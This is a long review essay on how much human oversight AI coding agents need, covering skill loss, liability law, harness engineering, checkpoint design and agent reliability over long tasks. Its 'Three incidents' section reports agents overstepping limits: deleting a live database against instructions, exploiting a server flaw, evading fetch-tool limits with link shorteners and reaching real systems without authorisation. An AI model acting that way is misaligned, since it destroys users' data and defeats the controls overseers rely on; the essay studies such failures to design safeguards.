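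These were short experiments, mostly on toy problems. Evidence from real jobs is more relevant but weaker. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. Developers could presumably agree if this had happened once, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens. The researchers also found that understanding was associated with having written the code or sharing conventions across the team, not with seniority. A team might therefore keep some of its understanding by making agents follow conventions everyone already knows.

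*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept code they can't yet explain. When a bug appears, they ask an agent to diagnose and fix it, and they rely on tests to catch any damage. This is reasonable as long as the agent can fix the bug, but when it can't, the developers have to learn the system in the middle of an emergency. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports another problem from practitioners' accounts, a reduced ability to steer and verify the AI. If that is common, a developer who stops following the code today will be less able to start again next year, which makes it risky to plan on stepping in only when it matters.

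Nobody has shown this on a large scale. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data can't settle whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because usage records show what people produce with AI, not what they could do alone. Developers also have a remedy short of writing everything by hand. Elezea's *We Should Be More Tired Than the Model* (2026) quotes the developer Nolan Lawson, who advises asking the agent how a change works and how it might fail until you understand all of it. The two people who averaged 86% in the Trio experiment did something similar, but a group that small is weak evidence.

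### Who answers for what ships

Because nobody can fire or sue an agent, supporters of close control argue that a person must be responsible for its work. Many add that nobody can honestly take responsibility for code they haven't read. One developer in the survey by Huang and colleagues independently reviews agents' output for this reason: "I am responsible for all code and deliverables".

The Linux kernel requires people who submit AI-generated code to take full responsibility for it. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, they must review all of that code, check the licensing and add a "Signed-off-by" line to the patch themselves. Agents must not add this line, which certifies, among other things, that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The policy arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings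 Attached*.

Kernel developers have been much less settled about disclosure. At first, contributors had to label AI-assisted patches with the model's name and version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026, *coding-assistants*) circulated a proposal to shorten the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the labels anyway. The Linux kernel documentation had the shorter label in September, and the version online in November had no label section, but the human signature requirement stayed in place throughout these changes.

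SQLite, the small database inside most phones, is stricter. In May 2026 its developers added an instruction file, apparently for outsiders who point agents at the code. Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, quotes its statement that the project "does not accept agentic code". The developers soon deleted the word "(currently)" from that statement. They accept agents' bug reports that include a reproducible test case, and they will look at a suggested fix before writing their own. But they also refuse pull requests from humans unless the sender has a prior agreement or has done the paperwork to put the code in the public domain, so the ban is weaker evidence of distrust in agents than it looks.

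Other projects welcome agents under certain conditions. Meltano's *Agentic Coding* guidelines invite contributions made with agents, but maintainers close any pull request that the sender doesn't appear to have reviewed, understood and tested. Rules like this protect maintainers' time as much as they assign blame. An agent can produce a patch in minutes that takes a volunteer an afternoon to check, and requiring the sender to review it first shifts some of that work back to the sender.

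A company that sells code no one has read cannot name a person who approved it. In its analysis of StrongDM's software factory, Stanford Law School considers an access-control product that fails because of an error no human saw. Liability might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product. If a customer asked how the software was built, the company could truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it and the scores were high enough, but the customer would still have no standard for judging whether that was acceptable. The contract would carry much the same disclaimers as one for software that people wrote and checked.

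The revised Product Liability Directive will soon make liability clearer in the European Union. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Covington (2025) explains that manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and that the new rules cover AI and other software. Software developers can therefore be liable in the same way as makers of physical goods (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Older products stay under the old rules, though according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial update may bring them under the new ones.

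Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, as Reed Smith points out, so the disclaimers that trouble Stanford Law School won't protect them here. Failing to provide security updates can also count as a defect. According to EUbusiness, the directive eases the burden of proof for victims who would struggle with a case's technical complexity. That could matter a good deal when even the seller can't explain the code. It is uncertain how evenly these rules will apply. In June, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that many member states were making little progress on putting the directive into national law.

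The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) supports the claim that someone must answer for the code a company ships, but not that someone must have read it. Since liability doesn't depend on fault, a company that reviewed every line is in principle as liable for a given defect as one that reviewed none. Review helps the company only if it prevents the defect, which is the quality argument again. Carelessness may still matter under national law, because the directive allows other claims, including those based on contract or fault.

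Volunteer projects want a named person behind each patch, presumably because they need someone to ask when it breaks. The directive doesn't explain this either, since it excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, according to the reference site Cyber Laws, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable.

### Replies to the three arguments

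One reply, which mainly concerns quality, is that rewriting code now takes little effort. If agents write messy code, other agents can replace it, so there is less reason to prevent the mess. Willison describes a medium-sized company that had coding agents rewrite its long-standing iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that covers both. One developer in the Huang study moved a project to a new framework in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. He didn't think his team had caught a single bug since, though he was also one of the nine who reviewed every change. Anthropic's second run at Fermat's Last Theorem produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first, so a fresh attempt can be tidier than the original.

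That proof had a checker, however, and most old software doesn't have one that covers everything people rely on. An agent rewriting the invoice system would need to know that the accounts department imports a spreadsheet every month. If neither the tests nor the documentation cover this, that knowledge exists only in the old code and in somebody's head. Easy rewriting therefore addresses Zechner's worry about clutter fairly well, but it addresses the worry about understanding only where someone has written down what the system must do. Whoever ships the rewrite is still accountable for it.

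Another reply is that even if errors accumulate and understanding fades, the remedy in both arguments is for people to read the code, and agents produce more than anyone can read. This also weakens the stricter version of the accountability argument, in which people may answer only for code they have read. The developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* describe this problem, with changes arriving faster and in larger units than reviewers can meaningfully inspect.

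The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion in *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026). Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, he points out, so reviewers could mostly keep up. Now reviewing takes longer, and the queue grows as long as work arrives faster than it is reviewed. A team that receives 25 pull requests a day and can review 20 will have 100 waiting after 20 working days. OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February. Old ones become impossible to merge because the code has changed, and their authors lose interest.

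His answer is to limit how much code comes in. Zechner's project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, and it has "OSS vacations", or breaks from open-source work. Ronacher and Zechner recommend much the same thing for different reasons. Zechner wants less code because errors accumulate, while Ronacher wants less because he is accountable for it. As long as he is accountable, Ronacher expects to remain the bottleneck, however fast the machine gets. If agents improved until they made almost no errors, Zechner would lose most of his reason for slowing down, but Ronacher's would still apply.

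Limiting the inflow is easy for an open-source maintainer, who loses little by closing a stranger's pull request, but harder for a company whose competitor doesn't slow down. It also helps only if people use the extra time to review well, which they may not. Ronacher sees pressure to let machines fix customers' problems and other machines review the fixes, while people rubber-stamp them in the morning. He finds this unappealing and says he doesn't know what it would take to make it work.

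One reply on accountability is that organisations already answer for code their managers have never read. A bank is responsible for its payment software even though its chief executive doesn't inspect it. Ronacher himself raises a version of this. Once cloth came from factories, the factory took the blame for a bad piece and replaced it, instead of the individual weaver being blamed. He allows that software might go the same way if people manage to push accountability upwards, but in February he couldn't see how that would happen. The EU's new liability rules are at least part of an answer for harm from defective products, because they hold the manufacturer responsible regardless of who read the code.

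This shows that a company can be responsible for code even if nobody there has read every line. But the bank's chief executive can at least call someone who knows the payment software. Stanford Law School accepts that agents may well write better code than humans, but worries about a company with nobody to call, where no one knows why the software failed or how to fix it. If the monthly import breaks, the shop can accept the blame within minutes, but somebody still has to work out that a fix for German invoices changed the dates.

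## The case for steering only at chosen points

A third group concludes that where people steer matters more than how much they steer, because human attention is limited. Developers can't keep up with their agents if they read everything, and even if they read nothing, somebody still has to know what the tests should cover. This group wants people to set limits on what an agent can do, build checks that run automatically, and personally make only the few decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

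In the invoice example, one question after the agent's search could have prevented the damage: should the new date order also apply to the accounts export?

### In, on and outside the loop

People often describe oversight as keeping "a human in the loop". In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks there are two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, see how well it serves them and revise the idea. The "how loop" produces the software, including the code, tests and designs that go into it. Morris expects people to keep running the why loop because they are the ones who want the result, so the dispute is about the how loop.

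Someone outside the how loop says what the software should do and leaves the rest to agents, as in vibe coding. Someone in the loop inspects what the agents produce, often line by line. Morris recommends a position he calls "on the loop", where people design and maintain the how loop and agents run it.

When an agent makes a mistake, a developer in the loop fixes the code or tells the agent to fix it, while a developer on the loop changes whatever allowed the mistake. With the scrambled spreadsheet, a sensible developer would do both, restoring the export's old date order and adding a test that exports a sample spreadsheet and tries to import it, so that no later change can break the import unnoticed.

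Morris grants that nobody needs clean code for its own sake. But agents also work faster in a well-structured codebase, so letting them make a mess wastes time and money. He objects to keeping people in the loop because they become a bottleneck, although he accepts that a person can sometimes fix in seconds a problem that an agent keeps trying and failing to solve.

Morris's position may not be entirely stable. As a next step, he describes agents proposing improvements to the how loop, with automatic approval for the ones that score well. He suspects that for standard, frequently repeated work, this will look a lot like humans outside the loop. StrongDM's engineers also repaired the process instead of individual changes, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear. The main difference is that StrongDM banned people from reviewing code, and Morris has no such rule.

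### Harness engineering

Morris calls the work of building and maintaining the how loop "harness engineering". The harness here includes both the program that runs the model's tool calls and the specifications, quality checks and guidance that shape the agent's work. Osmani's *Own the Outer Loop* compares the model to an engine and the harness to the car around it.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a product this way. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned handwritten code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and later seven. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

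The team's principle was "enforcing invariants, not micromanaging implementations". An invariant is a condition that must hold whatever else changes. For example, the agents must check the format of data that enters the program, but they may choose how. Each area of the program has fixed layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Once written, custom lint rules steer every later run, even when nobody is present, by rejecting code that breaks these conditions. Their error messages include repair instructions, which the agent reads before its next attempt.

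The engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and judged the outcomes. They could review pull requests but didn't have to. By February, Codex could go from reproducing a bug to merging the fix on a single prompt, consulting a person only when the job required judgement. Lopopolo doesn't explain how the agent recognises when judgement is required, which is a large gap because steering only at chosen points depends on it.

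Lopopolo also gives no defect rate, and the product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, where a bad change could do only limited harm. He says that for his team "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible at a slower pace of work. The harm a bad change can do seems at least as important as the pace, since a bank's agents could work just as fast and their mistakes would still be expensive to correct.

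*Harness Engineering – first thoughts*, a response to Lopopolo on Martin Fowler's website, argues that a harness should direct human input to where it matters most, and need not aim to remove it. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, want agents to help direct that input. They call an agent steerable if it stops at meaningful *control points*, such as a choice between two approaches or a commitment that later work will build on, and then does what the person decides. The agent keeps control of low-level actions.

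They propose measuring how well an agent responds by comparing what it does after an intervention, τ′, with what it should have done, τ*:

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

Here sim measures similarity, and E is the average over control points and interventions. If the developer says "Only change the invoice page" and the agent edits the shared function anyway, the similarity is low. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's control points with those an expert would choose. An agent could obey every correction and still do badly on this comparison if it kept asking about variable names and never about the spreadsheet. Both measures are proposals, and the paper reports no scores for existing agents.

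Many people already divide the work roughly this way. Osmani cites Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did about 80% of the execution.

### Where to put a checkpoint

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. For everyday software work, four questions cover most of what matters.

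How much steering a task needs depends on whether the team can undo the agent's work, how far damage can spread, whether a program can check the result, and how new the task is for this agent and this codebase. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want stricter limits on an agent that deletes a database or sends an email outside the organisation than on one that only drafts the email. A fault in a page that one employee uses stays there, while a fault in a shared function reaches everything that calls it. A program can check a mathematical proof, but not whether a logo is compelling. If the agent has already added twenty similar pages to a site, the team has some evidence about how the next one will go.

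*HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, turns similar questions into a lookup table. The team rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that type of task before. The table gives a tier of autonomy from 1 to 4. A well-defined, easily verified task with a long record of success gets Tier 4 if errors would be minor, but only Tier 2 if they could have legal, financial or safety consequences. An AI that has never done a type of task starts at Tier 1, however capable it is in general, and can move up only through evidence from the lower tiers. If errors would be serious, the table marks untested work "AI-restricted".

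Osmani thinks agents can have more autonomy in rewriting a payment engine than in automating documentation, if the payment engine has strong tests, reviewer agents and a clean way to roll back, while nobody has settled what the documentation should say. *HAIF* would keep the payment work at Tier 2 or below however good the tests were. Osmani is right that a task's name is a poor guide to its risk. But rolling back the code doesn't recover money that the new version has already sent to the wrong people, so the stricter limit seems justified for the release, though not necessarily for the coding before it.

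The four questions lead to quite different checkpoints for three common tasks:

| Question | Throwaway prototype | Feature in an old codebase | Production database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team undo it? | Yes, by deleting it | Usually, until customers or other code rely on it | Not always, once the old data is gone |
| How far can damage spread? | No further than the prototype, if it has no real data or passwords | To anything that shares the changed code | To every program and customer that uses the database |
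| Can a program check it? | Partly, but looking at it is quicker | Only the behaviour that tests cover | Partly, by a trial on a copy |
| How new is the task? | Often very new, but mistakes are cheap | The agent may not know the codebase's unwritten rules | Each migration is different |
| Where should a person step in? | When the prototype is finished | Before changes to shared code, and at acceptance | At the plan, and before any step that destroys data |

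An agent building a prototype needs hardly any steering until someone decides to keep the code. That decision changes how much steering the agent needs, and the code then needs checks that nobody has built.

A migration changes how a live database stores its data. Suppose the shop wants to replace its single column of customers' names with separate columns for first and last names. The agent can add the new columns, fill them from the old one and switch the shop's programs over. While the old column stays in place, the team can go back, though it may have to repair names that customers have edited in the meantime. Deleting the old column is the step the team can't easily reverse. A program can confirm beforehand that no customer has disappeared, but it may not detect that the migration has split a Spanish customer's two surnames. So a person should check a sample of names that are hard to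 split and make sure the backup works before allowing the deletion. The agent can do everything else without approval for each command, ideally using a database account without permission to delete.

### Three incidents

In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes. Anyone asking the four questions would have put a technical barrier in front of deleting production data. The user's instruction left the agent with the access it needed to delete the database. Replit later began separating development databases from live ones.

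Columbia University's DAPLab makes the same complaint about written rules in general. Instruction files and stored memories add text to the prompt, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. The lab tries to fix this by asking the agent to write its plan in a separate file and tick off each step after testing it, or by putting the relevant rules at the top of the prompt, but an agent can ignore those instructions too.

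Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of which involved US government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

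The form is an easy case for the four questions because nobody can unsend it and it goes to people outside the company. The shortened links are a harder case because fetching a web page is so routine that a developer who considered each action separately would probably have allowed it. The limit would work better at the edge of the system, where a program can control which sites the agent reaches, including through a redirect.

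That works only if the limit exists. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anyone who believed the environment was sealed would have wrongly concluded that damage couldn't spread. Somebody should test a barrier before relying on it, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside.

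All three incidents are easier to judge in hindsight. The same questions would also have led to checks on many harmless deletions and forms, and it is impossible to tell how many from a handful of failures.

### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

A team's trust in an agent changes with experience, so it may need to revisit its answers to the four questions rather than turn them into fixed settings. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy as it works with a developer. Two of the five researchers also helped write the five-level autonomy scale.

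They first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 engineers) and losing their own understanding of the codebase (12). Eleven of 21 is a bare majority of a small group, so the survey supports little more than treating milestone check-ins as a sensible default.

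Hedwig sorts the developer's rules into hard constraints and guidance. The program around the model enforces hard constraints, such as a ban on editing the folder `config/prod/`, whatever the model proposes. Hedwig adds guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, to the prompt when it seems relevant.

If an action breaks no hard constraint, a small statistical model called a logistic regression scores it. This model multiplies each of 13 features of the action by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

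score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The features include the size of the change, how much code it could affect, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the language model's stated confidence. In the researchers' demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead but appear in a summary for the developer to inspect later. Hedwig stops and prompts the developer when an action scores below 0.20.

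Hedwig adjusts the weights slightly after each of the developer's decisions. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor utility file after five approvals, and more likely to ask about a file that other programs depend on after three refusals. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest. Separately, the language model can stop on its own when it identifies a significant design choice.

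The researchers tested Hedwig on two small tasks: adding a summary feature to a web service, then letting users filter the summary by priority. Together, the tasks required 11 file changes. The researchers invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, and trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each, replayed three times. They gave Claude Code the same preferences in its instruction file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve.

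| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code did not ask about two changes to function signatures, the lines that define what a function takes in, although its instruction file explicitly told it to. An AGENTS.md file may therefore not be a reliable safeguard. Hedwig asked the permissive developer extra questions partly because its designers wanted some control over structural changes even when the developer trusts the agent.

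Shukla and colleagues call their evaluation illustrative. They ran each condition once, without real developers, and left Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts out of the count. They explain that increasing a weight makes automatic approval more likely, yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one. Either the explanation has the sign backwards for that feature, or Hedwig learned the opposite of what it should have. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether the developer could undo a change, which both Osmani and Tomašev and colleagues treat as central.

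### Points nobody thought of

One objection is that nobody knows in advance which points matter. Wang and colleagues largely agree, writing that agents have no principled way to find control points and present them to users. DAPLab reports that when agents do ask questions, they tend to ask shallow ones and miss the most important ones.

But the four questions only require someone to work out where a mistake would do serious harm, not to predict the mistake itself. In the invoice example, nobody remembered the monthly import, but the agent's search did show that invoices, emails and a spreadsheet all used the same date function. If the agent had been required to ask before changing code used in several places, it would have stopped before changing that function. Somebody would still have had to find out what the accounts department did with the spreadsheet, and a busy developer might have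 approved the change without checking.

Tomašev and colleagues partly accept the objection. For highly uncertain work, they want agents to call for a person when a problem turns up, instead of relying on checkpoints chosen beforehand. They worry that agents comply with any request that breaks no explicit rule, even when the context makes it doubtful. There is some evidence that agents ask for help. Osmani recalls an Anthropic study in which, on some of the hardest tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The comparison doesn't show whether it asked about the right things, and auto mode discourages such questions.

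Teams should therefore expect to miss some points, which is a good reason to make as much of the work as possible easy to undo. A tested backup protects data even from mistakes nobody thought to list.

### The price of the checks

Checks also take time to build, possibly more than they save in steering. OpenAI's team made slower progress than expected at first because its agents lacked the necessary tools and structure. The agents also copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers then wrote their standards into the repository and had agents look for breaches on a regular schedule. People could review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute.

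Even the written guidance needed upkeep. One enormous AGENTS.md file crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents, plus automatic checks and a recurring agent to keep those documents current. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect similar results without a similar investment. His team could spread that work over 1,500 pull requests, but someone who uses an agent to change a small script twice a year should probably just read the changes.

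Wang and colleagues point out that tests can also shift the work instead of reducing it. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the developer has to check whether the tests capture the intended behaviour. Tests are most useful when they record a requirement once and save people from checking it repeatedly. The colour of a button in a prototype is not a good candidate for a test, but the spreadsheet import is, because any later change to the date function could break it.

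Some of the most valuable limits take little effort to set up. Giving an agent a database account that can't delete anything may take only a few minutes, and it protects against a whole class of mistakes. But Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring an agent closely enough for high-consequence work can cost so much that it is cheaper to use a human. A team with one delicate migration a year might reasonably have a person write it and ask the agent to look for mistakes.

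## How small deviations grow with the size of the task

Checking an agent's work is worthwhile only if it prevents more trouble than it causes. Zechner argues for slowing agents down because he assumes that small errors accumulate enough to make checking worthwhile. Simple arithmetic supports him. If an agent gets each step of a job right 99.5% of the time, mistakes at different steps are independent, and any mistake spoils the whole job, then the chance that a 100-step job succeeds is 0.995^100, or 61%. For a 500-step job, it is 8%.

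The number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On average the agent makes half a mistake in 100 steps and two and a half in 500, but the chance of a flawless result falls sharply. A program that moves money may need to be flawless, whereas someone might fix two or three small mistakes in an internal web page in ten minutes. These averages don't account for the fact that the most dangerous mistakes do more damage the longer they go unnoticed.

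### A half-life for agents

Nobody knows how many steps a real software task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task in the time a skilled person would need, as METR does. He then assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of that time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

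where h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can complete at other success rates. This length is 0.32 times h at 80% and 0.0145 times h at 99%. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

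METR's latest horizon comes from Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that horizon is 40 hours at 50% success, Ord's formula predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person about 13 hours and 99% on tasks that take about 35 minutes.

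The 40-hour figure could be far off, because most of the human times in METR's new test suite are estimates. Long tasks were also scarce in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, where only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 40-hour figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

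METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. Even an exact horizon of 40 hours therefore wouldn't mean that an agent can safely run alone for that long.

### Where the data depart from the model

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts that they would be about three times shorter. For GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. The gap was even wider in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, though METR corrected a mistake in its method soon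 afterwards.

A curve on which the risk of failure falls as the task goes on fits better. It needs one more number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives Ord's model, and a lower k makes the risk fall. Hamilton, whose analysis Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites, estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. With k at 0.7, the predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 27 minutes, close to METR's 25. The two versions have rather different implications for an agent with a 40-hour horizon:

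| Success rate | Longest task if the risk is constant (k = 1) | Longest task if the risk falls (k = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |

The constant-risk model is too pessimistic about tasks beyond the horizon. It gives a 160-hour task a 6% chance of success, while the other curve gives 16%. But it is too optimistic for anyone who needs to be nearly certain of success, and that error is more serious for a developer deciding whether to skip a check.

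Ord has accepted that his first model was probably wrong. Zhao quotes him concluding in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that their risk of failure declines as a task goes on. The curve doesn't by itself show that agents become more reliable once they are well into a job, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that among tasks near GPT-5's horizon (those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours), GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

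A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and that half of its tasks at every length are hard. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a constant risk would reduce this to 7% on eight-hour tasks, but the actual average is 29%, almost all of it from easy tasks. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a risk that rises during a task.

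Running the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. Zhao discusses an anonymous study that uses METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and finds that the risk rises as a task goes on. The study has to assume that longer tasks aren't also harder per minute, which METR's data can't confirm. It is therefore still unclear whether the risk rises or falls during a task.

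A minute of human time also isn't a consistent unit of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

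### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on knowledge that a newcomer wouldn't have. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on their real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

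In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success evidently depends a good deal on the kind of work, as well as its length.

Naam's comparison is a useful warning against assuming that METR's horizon applies to everyday work, but an 80% horizon is sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. Suppose an agent can't do a fifth of its tasks at any length, perhaps because it has no access to the necessary system. Any other failure then puts its success rate below 80%, even on the shortest tasks. So a horizon of a few minutes might mean that the agent goes off course quickly, or that staff give it some tasks it could never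 do. Closer steering would help with the first problem, but the second calls for better access or different tasks.

### Mistakes that tests catch and mistakes they miss

In the simplest model a failed step is final, but a coding agent can often recover, as it did when a test failed during the invoice fix. In its original paper, METR compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the failed action. Suppose tests catch four out of every five mistakes and the agent fixes every mistake they catch. An error rate of 0.5% per step then falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 500 steps rises from 8% to 61%.

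A misread intention is different because the code does what the agent meant it to do. Suppose the agent changes the shared date function, and all the tests pass, but the change scrambles the dates in the accounts spreadsheet. The developer then asks for a monthly refund report. The agent builds it from the spreadsheet, notices that some rows have the day first and others the month first, and writes code to handle both, with tests that expect the mixture. If the developer restores the spreadsheet's old date order, the report breaks and several tests fail.

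Every step after the first was reasonable given the code the agent found. The tests would now also fail if someone corrected the mistake. A model of independent steps can't represent this, because it counts one early mistake and treats everything after it as successful.

METR's horizons probably understate this problem too. Its tasks are written to be clear, so the agent has less room to misunderstand them than a one-line prompt that leaves several choices open. The original paper found that agents struggled most where they had no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. The spreadsheet is an example of both.

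### Experiments on long runs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long execution separately from planning, using a synthetic task in which models received the plan and all the facts they needed and only had to carry out simple steps. Their accuracy at each step still fell as the run went on, partly because they made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this effect, but letting them reason before answering largely did.

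Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of arithmetic in which it multiplied a number, added another and carried the result into the next step. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one.

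In the 48-step version, the share of runs with every step right was also about 50 percentage points lower than if the second half had been as reliable as the first. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps.

In a follow-up experiment on Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists of numbers in the prompt lowered the score by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by only 1.3. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop. So part of the decline on long tasks comes from the difficulty of working with a longer text. Both models are small and worked without tests to reveal their mistakes, so the drop may be a different size for today's coding agents. Still, the result gives developers a reason to keep material the agent doesn't need out of the prompt.

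These experiments use tasks with one right answer, so they can't show whether code decays as an agent extends it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly. An agent writes a program, then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new requirements. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in all, or five to six per problem. The requirements force the agent to make design decisions but don't dictate how to organise the code, so a poor early choice can get in the way later.

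None of the 15 agents completed a single problem, but this is weak evidence of compounding. The best agent passed 14.8% of the stages, and an agent that passes about one stage in seven would almost never pass five in a row, even if the stages were independent.

The code itself is better evidence. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found it 2.3 times as verbose, meaning more of it was redundant, and 2.0 times as eroded, meaning more of its complexity was in functions that were already complicated. The human-written projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller margins.

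This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing Zechner's claim, and it supports him on clutter. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the human programmers weren't solving the same problems. Public projects with long histories may also have survived partly because somebody maintained them. The agents date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The result shows that code tends to decay when agents keep adding to it, but regular repairs, like those OpenAI's team scheduled, might prevent that.

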